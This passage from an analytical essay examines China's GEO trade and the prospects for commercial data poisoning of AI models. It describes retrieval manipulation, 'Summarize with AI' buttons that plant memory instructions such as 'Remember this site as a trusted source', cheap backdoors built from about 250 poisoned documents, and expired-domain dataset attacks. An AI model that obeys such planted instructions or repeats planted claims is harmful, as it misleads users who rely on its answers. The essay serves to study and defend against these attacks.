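Anyone who clicks has already visited the company's site, so they are more likely than most people to become a customer, and the button costs almost nothing to add. A business therefore has little to lose by trying, even if the instruction seldom works. Microsoft said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its own assistant, Copilot, no longer responded as earlier reports had described. It did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether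 anybody bought anything. Its post opens with a finance chief who makes a costly mistake by signing a contract worth millions on a manipulated assistant's advice, but the example is hypothetical.

Anyone who inspects the link can read the instruction, which names the company that benefits. A criminal would avoid leaving such evidence. The 31 companies presumably saw the button as ordinary marketing, or did not look closely at what their marketing software did.

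### Did the buyers sell more?

GEO companies measure their work by mentions. Beijing Youth Daily describes how a provider asks chatbots a set of questions before and after the work. If the brand is missing the first time and appears with the right description the second time, the trade calls this basic delivery. The client then knows that the provider's test questions produced a mention, but has to guess how many real customers asked something similar.

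| Case | What the planting affected | Money made from the changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| CCTV's wristband | Retrieval | None, as there was nothing to buy |
| The Paper's clinic and supplement maker | Retrieval, judging by the hours it took | None, as neither business was real |
| Ahrefs' paperweight maker | Retrieval, most likely | None, for the same reason |
| Ordinary clients of GEO companies | Retrieval, as far as anyone has shown | No published figures |
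| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Memory, where the instruction worked | No published figures |
| The Shanghai articles about carmakers | Nothing shown, as people read the articles themselves | None shown, as the 80,000 yuan came from views |

The only report of a customer losing money describes a small fraud. In *AI被投毒案例是怎么回事*, the consumer affairs blogger Laoli Kan Xiaofei (2026) writes that a man in Zhengzhou asked an AI assistant how to get his washing machine repaired, and it gave him a fake customer service number. The repairman spent four minutes pretending to fix the machine and charged him 240 yuan, about $35. The blogger says that fraudsters had used GEO to plant the number, but doesn't show that they were targeting chatbots. Fake repair hotlines were a problem on search engines before chatbots existed, and an assistant that searches the web could have picked up one of the old pages.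 Either way, the fraudsters already had a way to collect the money, because the victim paid the repairman in person.

The providers clearly make money, but this doesn't mean that their clients do, just as with hired spam in 2008. A company may keep paying for GEO because it fears that its competitors are paying for it too.

### Where honest GEO ends

A company that publishes accurate test results, keeps its product pages up to date and formats them for software to read is doing GEO, and it harms nobody. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor interviewed by Beijing Youth Daily, says that whether such work is poisoning depends only on whether it contains false information. False praise counts as much as false criticism. He thinks many people in the trade don't realise that they are breaking the law. Invented rankings fail his test. In one of the newspaper's examples, an obscure liquor brand placed articles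 on small websites claiming a higher overall score than Moutai, China's most famous spirit, and several chatbots then listed it among the top ten.

The law professor Chen Bing and his assistant Zhu Jiayi (2026) apply a broader test in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*. They ask whether the content is true, whether the company spread it by proper means, whether readers can tell it is promotion, and whether it misleads consumers or harms fair competition. Publishing the same true statement many times doesn't break the law by itself. But a company can choose and repeat true statements until a chatbot's answer is badly one-sided, and they accept that such cases are hard to judge.

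One provider that Chen Guici interviewed described its work as honest and said it checked every article for false claims. When asked about bad reviews, such as complaints of slow service, it offered to publish enough positive material to cover them. Even if every article were true, a shopper who asked a chatbot about the service would still get the wrong impression. This work would pass Fu's test but might fail Chen Bing and Zhu's.

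The "Summarize with AI" buttons are a clearer case for the broader test. "Remember this site as a trusted source" is an instruction, so it can't be false in the way a ranking can. The button is deceptive because it is labeled as a way to get a summary but also gives the chatbot that instruction. A paid article that hides the payment is deceptive too. One GEO salesperson told CCTV that people trust what chatbots tell them because they don't know it is advertising. A seller who depends on customers not knowing this is probably deceiving them, whatever the article says.

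### Laws, fines and pledges

Chinese regulators have relied on existing laws, which Johnson (2026) lists in *Regulating AI Marketing In China*. The Advertising Law bans false claims and requires advertisements to be recognisable as such, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers manipulated reputations, and the consumer protection law gives buyers a right to truthful information.

How much a regulator has to prove depends on the charge. Chen Bing and Zhu explain that a company which publishes an invented ranking has broken the rules on false publicity, even if no chatbot quoted it and nobody believed it. It is much harder to show that a company interfered with a chatbot's operation, because a chatbot that quotes a false page may be working as its developer intended. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently the next day, so investigators would need repeated tests over time and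 records of what the company had published and where.

ITHome's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* reports two fines that illustrate the difference. Regulators in Shenzhen fined a small GEO company 50,000 yuan for false publicity. They found that it had probed chatbots to learn what they tend to quote, then published made-up industry scores on several social platforms. In June, regulators in Beijing's Chaoyang district had fined another provider the same amount for inventing figures about itself, including a market share of 49% and a renewal rate of 99%. The Beijing regulators argued that this had disturbed the normal running of AI search products, which is the harder claim to prove on Chen Bing and Zhu's reading.

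A fine of 50,000 yuan is about $7,200, or one quarter's fee from one of the listed companies in Caixin Global's report. A provider with 200 clients who each pay 1,000 yuan a month takes in 2.4 million yuan a year, so a fine of that size every year would cost it about 2% of its revenue. ITHome does not mention any penalty for the clients of either company.

Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer quoted by Dong (2026) in *大模型被“投毒”之后，AI时代需要寻找责任的“锚点”*, says the merchant who ordered the false claims would be primarily liable. The GEO company may share that liability or commit a separate offence, such as illegal business operations. A chatbot's developer would usually avoid liability if it couldn't have recognised the planted pages and it acted promptly after a complaint. It would share liability if it ignored obvious signs, such as a sudden flood of articles about an unknown product. China's 2023 rules on generative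 AI leave a gap, because the data-quality provision Zhang quotes requires developers to improve their training data, whereas the wristband articles reached chatbots through retrieval.

The industry has also made promises. Fourteen GEO companies launched a joint initiative in November 2025, four months before the broadcast, and ten companies signed a pledge on GEO from a national AI industry alliance in February 2026. CAICT began assessing providers' trustworthiness in March. Chen Guici reports no penalty for signatories that break their promises, and the pledge probably makes the least difference to signatories that are already honest.

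State agencies have wider aims than protecting shoppers. The internet regulator made "AI data poisoning" a priority of a campaign against misuse of AI, and the Ministry of State Security warned in April that the trade endangers national security, as Wang Li (2026) reported for CCTV. The China Media Project argues that official language about poisoning combines a real consumer problem with the Communist Party's fear of hostile ideas, and helps justify tighter control of what chatbots may say. CCTV is owned by the state, which wants this control, so it had reason to exaggerate the danger. The Paper's test found much the same thing, but The Paper is also state-owned.

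### Ranking the sources

Chatbot developers can reduce the problem by trusting some websites more than others. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, now sorts its sources into levels. Government sites, registered company sites, reports from recognised institutions and national news organisations come first. Local and trade media with a news licence are used as supporting evidence. Accounts that anyone can open, like the ones the wristband's promoter used, are treated as high-risk. Caixin Global reports that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao filters its sources in several stages and that Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature.

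This would have stopped the wristband, but it leaves two gaps. First, GEO companies already buy space on trade and local news sites because chatbots give those sites more weight, and they use open accounts mainly for volume or for material that a news site would reject. Lower trust in open accounts makes their work more expensive but doesn't end it. Second, company websites rank at the top. This protects a firm like the imaginary Xarumei from strangers' stories, but it also gives a firm's own boasts a high level of trust from the start.

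Some Chinese journalists and academics want the government to issue an approved list of sources for chatbots, similar to its existing list for online news. An executive of People's Daily Online told the newspaper that the scandal was good news for media companies, since chatbots would have to rely on them. Such a list would give those companies a great deal of power over chatbots' answers. Independent reviewers and ordinary customers, who are often the first to say a product is bad, would lose whatever influence they have.

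Labelling paid content would be a gentler remedy, and China has used it before. Wei Zexi, a student with cancer, died after spending nearly 200,000 yuan at a hospital he had found near the top of Baidu's search results, and the outcry led to rules that require search engines to mark paid results as advertisements. Baidu sold those positions, so it knew which ones to mark. A chatbot's developer isn't paid by a GEO company's clients, so it can't tell which articles somebody paid for. Only the websites that sell the space know that, so a labelling rule would have to start with them.

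Ranking sources during retrieval also does nothing to keep paid articles out of training data. Li told CCTV that a single website may publish several hundred of them a day. At 300 a day and 1,000 tokens each, such a site would produce about 110 million tokens a year. That is slightly more than 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training set, or about the lowest poison rate that Graf and colleagues tested. No single brand would come near that rate, because the articles promote hundreds of different clients and filters would remove many of the articles. The sellers could still slightly influence future models without trying to.

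### Has the trade shrunk?

Three months after the broadcast, Beijing Youth Daily found that the business had never stopped and that the publicity had brought it to more people's attention. Providers now advertised "source management" and more accurate "brand cognition" instead of offering to make a chatbot recommend a product. In September, Yicai's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026) reported that dishonest GEO was still rampant. It also reported that 70% of medium-sized and large companies had put GEO in their marketing budgets, though that figure includes honest work.

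Nobody has published the trade's income since March, and Analysys forecast twelvefold growth two months before the programme aired, so there are no figures yet to answer the question. The precedent Johnson cites suggests a slow response. CCTV's consumer programme exposed abuses in targeted online advertising about ten years earlier, and the campaigns and legal changes that followed took roughly three years.

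## Does the history of network attacks predict the future of data poisoning?

People who expect data poisoning to become a business often reason from the history of networks. Attackers mostly wanted fun or fame until money began to move through networks, and then criminals took over. Money is now starting to move through AI models, in advertising, shopping and agents that act for their users, so these people expect criminals to take over data poisoning too. HP's researchers made a similar forecast in 2022. According to SecurityWeek, they wrote their history of cybercrime to work out what would come next. They predicted, among other things, that the poisoning of AI models would grow.

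### What the history supports

The claim about networks is broadly true but leaves out a long delay. Someone tried ransomware in 1989, but ransomware took more than twenty years to become a large business because criminals had no good way to collect the money.

The history also covers every kind of attack on networks, while the forecast is about a single technique. Self-spreading programs became a business because spammers would rent the computers they captured. Defacing home pages never did, even though websites were soon handling far more money than in 1996, because nobody pays for a defaced page. If AI follows the same course, people will attack AI systems for money, as the companies that plant pages for chatbots to find already do. But poisoning training data still might not become a business, just as defacing home pages didn't.

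Poisoning an AI model is also a less direct way to make money than breaking into a bank account. A thief with a stolen bank password can transfer the money. Someone who changes a chatbot's answer about shoes only influences what customers buy, so they profit only if they sell shoes or work for someone who does. This kind of poisoning would therefore suit the spammers who advertised pills, but not the card thieves of the 2006 chat channels. Thieves would have a motive to poison agents that pay bills or run commands.

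Customers seem to be moving to AI. Dong quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that visits to traditional search engines would fall 25% by 2026 and AI would handle half of search traffic by 2028. Sellers who have spent decades trying to influence search results have good reason to follow their customers.

### The best evidence for the forecast

Spammers have already poisoned a commercial model for money by marking their own messages as "not spam" in Gmail. This is better evidence about future data poisoning than any analogy with worms or viruses, because the spammers used the same technique.

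A simple backdoor is also cheap. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents regardless of the model's size, so developers can't rely on growing datasets to make the attack too expensive.

Criminals already have most of the tools they need to poison training data. Graf and colleagues modelled their attacker on social botnets, in which one person controls large numbers of fake accounts, and the attacker posts through the same comment boxes as ordinary comment spam. People also trade in expired web addresses. According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier buyers exploited the lapsed addresses of banks, spread malicious software, took over e-mail accounts and showed advertisements. Any of these buyers could have added poisoned pictures at little extra cost. They may have had little reason to, since they already had other ways to make money from expired addresses.

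It may also be too early to judge. Fifteen years passed between the Morris worm and the market in hijacked home computers, and ChatGPT came out only four years ago. GEO companies could make a market for data poisoning develop sooner, because they already have paying clients, writers and accounts. A GEO company that learned how to change trained models could offer the service to its clients immediately.

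### Why poisoning is harder to turn into a business

Unlike a ransomware victim, a developer can usually go back to an earlier copy of its model or data. An extortionist who keeps the trigger secret also has trouble being believed, because anyone can email a developer and claim to have poisoned its next model. The developer can't quickly check these claims, and most would be bluffs, so its best policy is to ignore them all, including the true ones.

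The delay makes it hard for attackers to learn from their attempts, a problem that the profit formula only partly captures. A spammer could change a message and count the sales within days. Someone who poisons pre-training data gets a result only when the developer trains a new model from scratch. If that happens once or twice a year, the attacker gets 10 to 20 tries at each developer in ten years. The attacker also can't tell why an attempt failed, since the crawler may have missed the material, a filter may have removed it, or post-training may have undone its effect. The attacker can practise on a small model, but the success of Hu and colleagues' backdoor depended heavily on how they wrote the poison, so poison that works on the small model may fail on the developer's.

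A few rich companies decide what the main chatbots learn, whereas the internet's early criminals faced millions of separate computer owners, many of whom never installed a security update. A chatbot developer can protect all its users by changing one filter, as Google could with Gmail. This concentration also helps attackers, because one success reaches all of a model's users. It probably helps defenders more as long as attackers need many attempts, because the developer sees every attempt while the attacker sees almost nothing.

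The HP researchers' own findings are a good argument against their forecast. The three leading exploits they identified in early 2022 were all at least four years old, and they concluded that criminals get a poor return from developing new exploits while the old ones still work. Retrieval manipulation similarly weakens the incentive to poison training data, since a planted page can change a chatbot's answer within hours for a few dollars.

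Some sellers may start poisoning training data if the easier method, planting web pages for chatbots to find, stops working. Spammers began to send mail through other people's computers only after blacklists had stopped them from using their own. DeepSeek and other developers now rank the websites that their chatbots consult, which could make planted pages ineffective. The forecast is more convincing when it depends on whether that happens than on the amount of money around AI.

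### Is search spam a better precedent than ransomware?

Hershkovitz counts search manipulation and link farms, which are groups of websites that exist to link to one another, among the forerunners of data poisoning. Search spam is a much closer precedent than ransomware for attacks meant to make a chatbot favour a brand.

| | Ransomware | Search spam | Planting a brand preference |
|---|---|---|---|
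| Who pays the attacker | The victim | The promoted site's owner or customers | The brand's owner or customers |
| When the attacker learns the result | Within days | Within days or weeks | After the next model comes out |
| Who can stop it | Each organisation, for itself | The search company | The model's developer |
| Whom the attack points to | Nobody, if the payment is hard to trace | The promoted site | The promoted brand |
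| Honest alternative | None | Search engine optimisation and advertisements | GEO and advertisements |

Search spam became a business, as ransomware did, but it grew up alongside a legitimate trade in making websites easier to find. Its customers included ordinary companies such as J.C. Penney, which denied knowing what its consultants had done. Search companies kept changing how they ranked pages, spammers kept adapting, and neither side won. If data poisoning develops the same way, most of its buyers will be marketing departments, which may not know that they are paying for it.

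The history of comment spam suggests that data poisoning may also be hard to stop. In January 2005, Google and other search companies introduced a tag that website owners could add to links in comments to stop them from improving anyone's search ranking. This removed much of the spammers' reward, but the spam continued because software posted it for almost nothing and not every site used the tag. Developers who filter out planted comments can expect people to keep posting them. Text written to fool search engines will also keep reaching training data, whether or not its writers had AI models in mind.

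The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool in many versions of Linux, is a better guide to backdoors in AI models than search spam is, because a hidden trigger brings in no customers. In March 2024 a software engineer discovered a backdoor in the tool. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan had hidden it there after spending more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer maintainer. Nobody demanded money, and many security specialists suspected a government. An attacker who can wait years and doesn't have to sell the result is more likely to work for a state than for a criminal gang.

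### How earlier forecasts turned out

Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, predicted the opposite of HP. They expected models to develop "a certain degree of immunity" as developers trained them with better detection. This would make poisoning more expensive and might discourage attackers. They also noted that attackers were using more powerful hardware and often trained a copy of the target model first.

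Filters and post-training seem to make it expensive to plant a brand preference in a large model, but a simple backdoor has not become more expensive as models have grown. Rising costs also don't explain why attacks are rare, because attacks were already rare before costs rose.

Four years after HP predicted that poisoning would grow, there is still no confirmed criminal case. In the same list, HP correctly predicted more fraud using deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Criminals had been impersonating bosses by e-mail for years and knew how to collect the money. Deepfakes improved one step of a fraud that already worked, while a poisoner still has to invent most of the steps.

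For years, anyone could have bought expired domains to poison picture datasets, so Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence of such attacks. They searched for domains that had been bought by somebody new and whose pictures had changed since the dataset's release. They started with CC3M, because they had its original pictures, and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. The only match was a domain bought by a speculator, who answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. A model trained on the result would have learned from the advertisements by accident. An exact comparison of the files produced two more candidates, but in both cases the original owner had let a record lapse and had saved the pictures again in a different form.

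LAION-400M was harder to check. More than 4 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed picture, so the team looked at a few thousand, or roughly one changed domain in a thousand. These included the 700 with the most changes, and none seemed malicious. The team had not kept the original pictures and had to compare numerical summaries, which a careful attacker might have been able to keep the same. The downloads also ended in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The search is therefore good evidence that nobody had attacked CC3M in this way and weaker evidence about LAION-400M, and it doesn't cover what people have done since chatbots became valuable.

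In a 2023 talk about this work, Carlini said there were about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and "almost no 'real' attacks". He attributed this to researchers often studying how much harm an attack could do without asking whether anyone could carry it out. That explanation is weaker now, because several teams have shown practical ways to get material into training data, one of them for $60, and criminals have still not visibly used them.

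Other researchers think that poisoning has already arrived. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) states that "several sources confirm that poisoning is already carried out in practice". For support it refers to a technical survey, and it also links to a newspaper story about Tay. Hershkovitz wrote in 2026 that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presented four real-world cases:

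| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users made a chatbot say offensive things, but Microsoft never explained how it learned |
| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter them, and altered neither |
| The Pravda network | Chatbots quoted its pages, but nobody has shown an effect on a trained model |
| Warfarin, 2018 | Researchers showed that altered data could mislead a model that helps doctors set doses of a blood thinner |

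Two of the four are researchers' demonstrations, which show that a patient attacker could do harm but not how many people are trying to.

### Did a quarter of companies suffer poisoning?

Companies have worried about poisoning for years. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack on their AI systems would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, more than chose any other attack. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, thought the fame of Tay, the company's chatbot, might explain this result. One financial company said it feared "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". But only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of such attacks, and 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer had no suitable tools against them. One security analyst, whose daily problems were fraudulent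 e-mails and malicious software, said the whole subject "looks futuristic".

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who worked with AI whether anyone had got round their systems' defences. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the team asked them to describe what had happened.

| What the 24 described | Number |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 2 |
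| Misleading a finished model | 3 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Attacks unrelated to machine learning | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner company's data labelers reportedly felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work, which is a personal grievance rather than a profit motive. Answering a later question, another person remembered something like poisoning, in which one very common malware family had skewed a detection model, but blamed a badly configured filter rather than an attacker.

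Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 5%. If all nine unclear answers were also poisoning, the share would be 7.9%. The team recruited through its own contacts and online communities, so the sample may not represent the industry.

In 2025 the figure jumped. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reported that 26% of organisations had been victims, and remarked that people had until then thought such attacks "more theoretical than widespread". The number comes from *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), written for IO, a company that sells security and compliance software. A polling firm asked 2,000 information security workers in the UK and 1,001 in the US which types of incident their business had experienced in the past 12 months.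 More chose data poisoning (26%) than ransomware (19%), and nearly as many chose it as chose phishing (30%), the fraudulent messages that almost every office receives.

Other answers in the same survey are hard to reconcile. Only 20% said that their organisation had lost no data in the past year, which implies that 80% had lost some, yet just 31% reported a data breach. And 71% said that their business had been fined for a breach or for breaking data protection rules. Some of those fines may have been for older incidents or other violations, but many people probably answered without much thought.

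Respondents who did think about it may have had different things in mind. Many companies buy their AI tools ready-made and train no models. Their staff may have counted a chatbot that repeated a planted document, or an accidental error in a dataset, as poisoning. Security staff also use the word when someone manipulates search results or the records that direct browsers to websites. Muncaster also groups the theft of training data with poisoning as a risk. In the same survey, 86% felt prepared to detect poisoning, defend against it and recover from it. Hershkovitz describes screening tools that struggle with well-made poison and audits that miss small distortions, so the respondents were either overconfident or thinking of something simpler.

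To guard against careless answers, Grosse and colleagues included an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still expressed high concern about it. IO could include a made-up attack in its next survey, and could ask respondents who report poisoning which model was affected and how they found out.

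### Could the attacks be going unnoticed?

Peters, IO's chief product officer, suggests in *how data poisoning works* that there may be more incidents than companies know of. That is possible, but it doesn't support the 26% figure, because people can't report attacks they haven't noticed. If the figure is right, about 780 people in the sample knew of a case, and some of these cases should by now have led to a lawsuit, an insurance claim or a public warning. Companies do hide embarrassing incidents, but they hid ransomware attacks too, and the public still learned of many of them.

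Published cases could be rare because attacks go unnoticed, but how likely that is depends on the attack. A planted brand preference has to appear in ordinary answers to make money, so anyone can look for it. The unexpected favourites in Parikh's tests were established names such as Brooks. Parikh wasn't looking for poison, but an unknown brand at the top of many lists would have stood out. A backdoor could stay hidden for years because its effects appear only with the trigger.

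Criminals who sell to one another also have trouble hiding completely. Researchers could study the card thieves of 2006 because the thieves had to advertise. If many people were selling backdoors or poisoned datasets, security companies that watch criminal forums would probably have seen some of the advertisements. This argument does not apply to a company that poisons data for its own benefit, because it doesn't have to advertise.

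Incident counts are not much help in predicting data poisoning, because they mix attacks on training data with attacks on the pages that chatbots retrieve. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident database, describes marketing firms as poisoning "AI training data", but the promoters of one wristband had only planted pages for chatbots to look up. In China Daily, Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) used the same label for the generative engine optimization (GEO) trade.

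According to United Daily News (2026), in *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*, China's Ministry of State Security defines poisoning as the injection of malicious samples into training data and says that businesses often use it in cut-throat competition. But the complete black-market supply chain it describes, from writing software to registering accounts and posting in bulk, is that of GEO. The ministry also warns of triggers that attackers hide in models through fine-tuning and plug-ins, but the newspaper's account includes no specific case. A rising number of "poisoning" incidents may therefore reflect only how much attention GEO is getting.

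### What would show that poisoning is turning into a business?

Each forecast below depends on a condition, and each could turn out to be wrong within a few years.

| If | Then expect | It is right if | It is wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pages keep fooling chatbots | Sellers to stay with retrieval until at least the end of 2028 | They go on charging by the article or the month | They start charging for each new model, and show its answers with web search switched off |
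| Developers make planted pages much less effective | Some sellers to move to training data within two or three years | Developers find floods of similar praise in crawled text or user ratings | Sellers buy advertisements and articles in trusted media instead |
| Agents spend money or run commands without asking anyone | Criminals to try backdoors, in small specialised models before the big chatbots | Investigators trace a theft to a trigger and reproduce it in the model | Agents handle large sums for years and thieves still rely on stolen passwords and planted pages |
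| Outsiders remain hard to trace | The first convictions for poisoning an AI company's training data to be of insiders | A court convicts an employee or contractor | A court convicts an outsider first |

Prices are the earliest sign of a market for data poisoning, but also the easiest to fake. Card thieves cheated one another, and a buyer of poisoned training data would have to wait months to discover a fraud. An advertisement alone would therefore be weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the seller took payment only after the new model had come out and favoured the client. Falling prices among several rival sellers would be stronger still, because the price of the Zeus banking malware fell once SpyEye competed with it.

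Prosecutions will probably lag behind the crime. The lawyer Zhang Yanlai told Dong that investigators of GEO struggle to collect evidence, decide which law applies, and identify who is responsible. Poisoning through a web crawler would be even harder to investigate, because months may separate the planted text from its effect. A lack of prosecuted outsiders would therefore be weak evidence that outsiders aren't poisoning data for money, but one case with a contract and a payment record would be strong evidence that they are.

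Insiders are easier to catch, as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model shows. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to servers that Wang's department had given up and ordered the deletion of another department's files. The command ran unnoticed for 17 hours and destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including training material and the company's own models. Wang claimed to have thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors found that Wang had promised to run an outsider's model on the company's computers and wanted to free up space for it. In March 2026 a court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered Wang to pay 204,000 yuan (about $29,000) in compensation. Wang appealed and lost.

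Wang deleted training data without trying to change how a model behaves, so this was not poisoning, but the motive is still informative. Wang wanted computing power, which anyone with a model to train can use immediately. Two of Grosse and colleagues' respondents also described thefts of computing resources, at least one of them by criminals who used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. An intruder at an AI company can profit from its computers the same day but would have to wait months to profit from its data.

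The best evidence would come from developers, since only they can see what their crawlers collect and their filters remove. Google set an example in 2018 when it disclosed the attacks on Gmail's filter. A similar report on a chatbot would cover how many coordinated attempts the developer found, how many reached the training data, and whether the finished model changed. Developers have a fair reason to withhold some of this, because attackers now get almost no feedback and a description of which material got through would give them some. Publishing only yearly totals would reveal much less.
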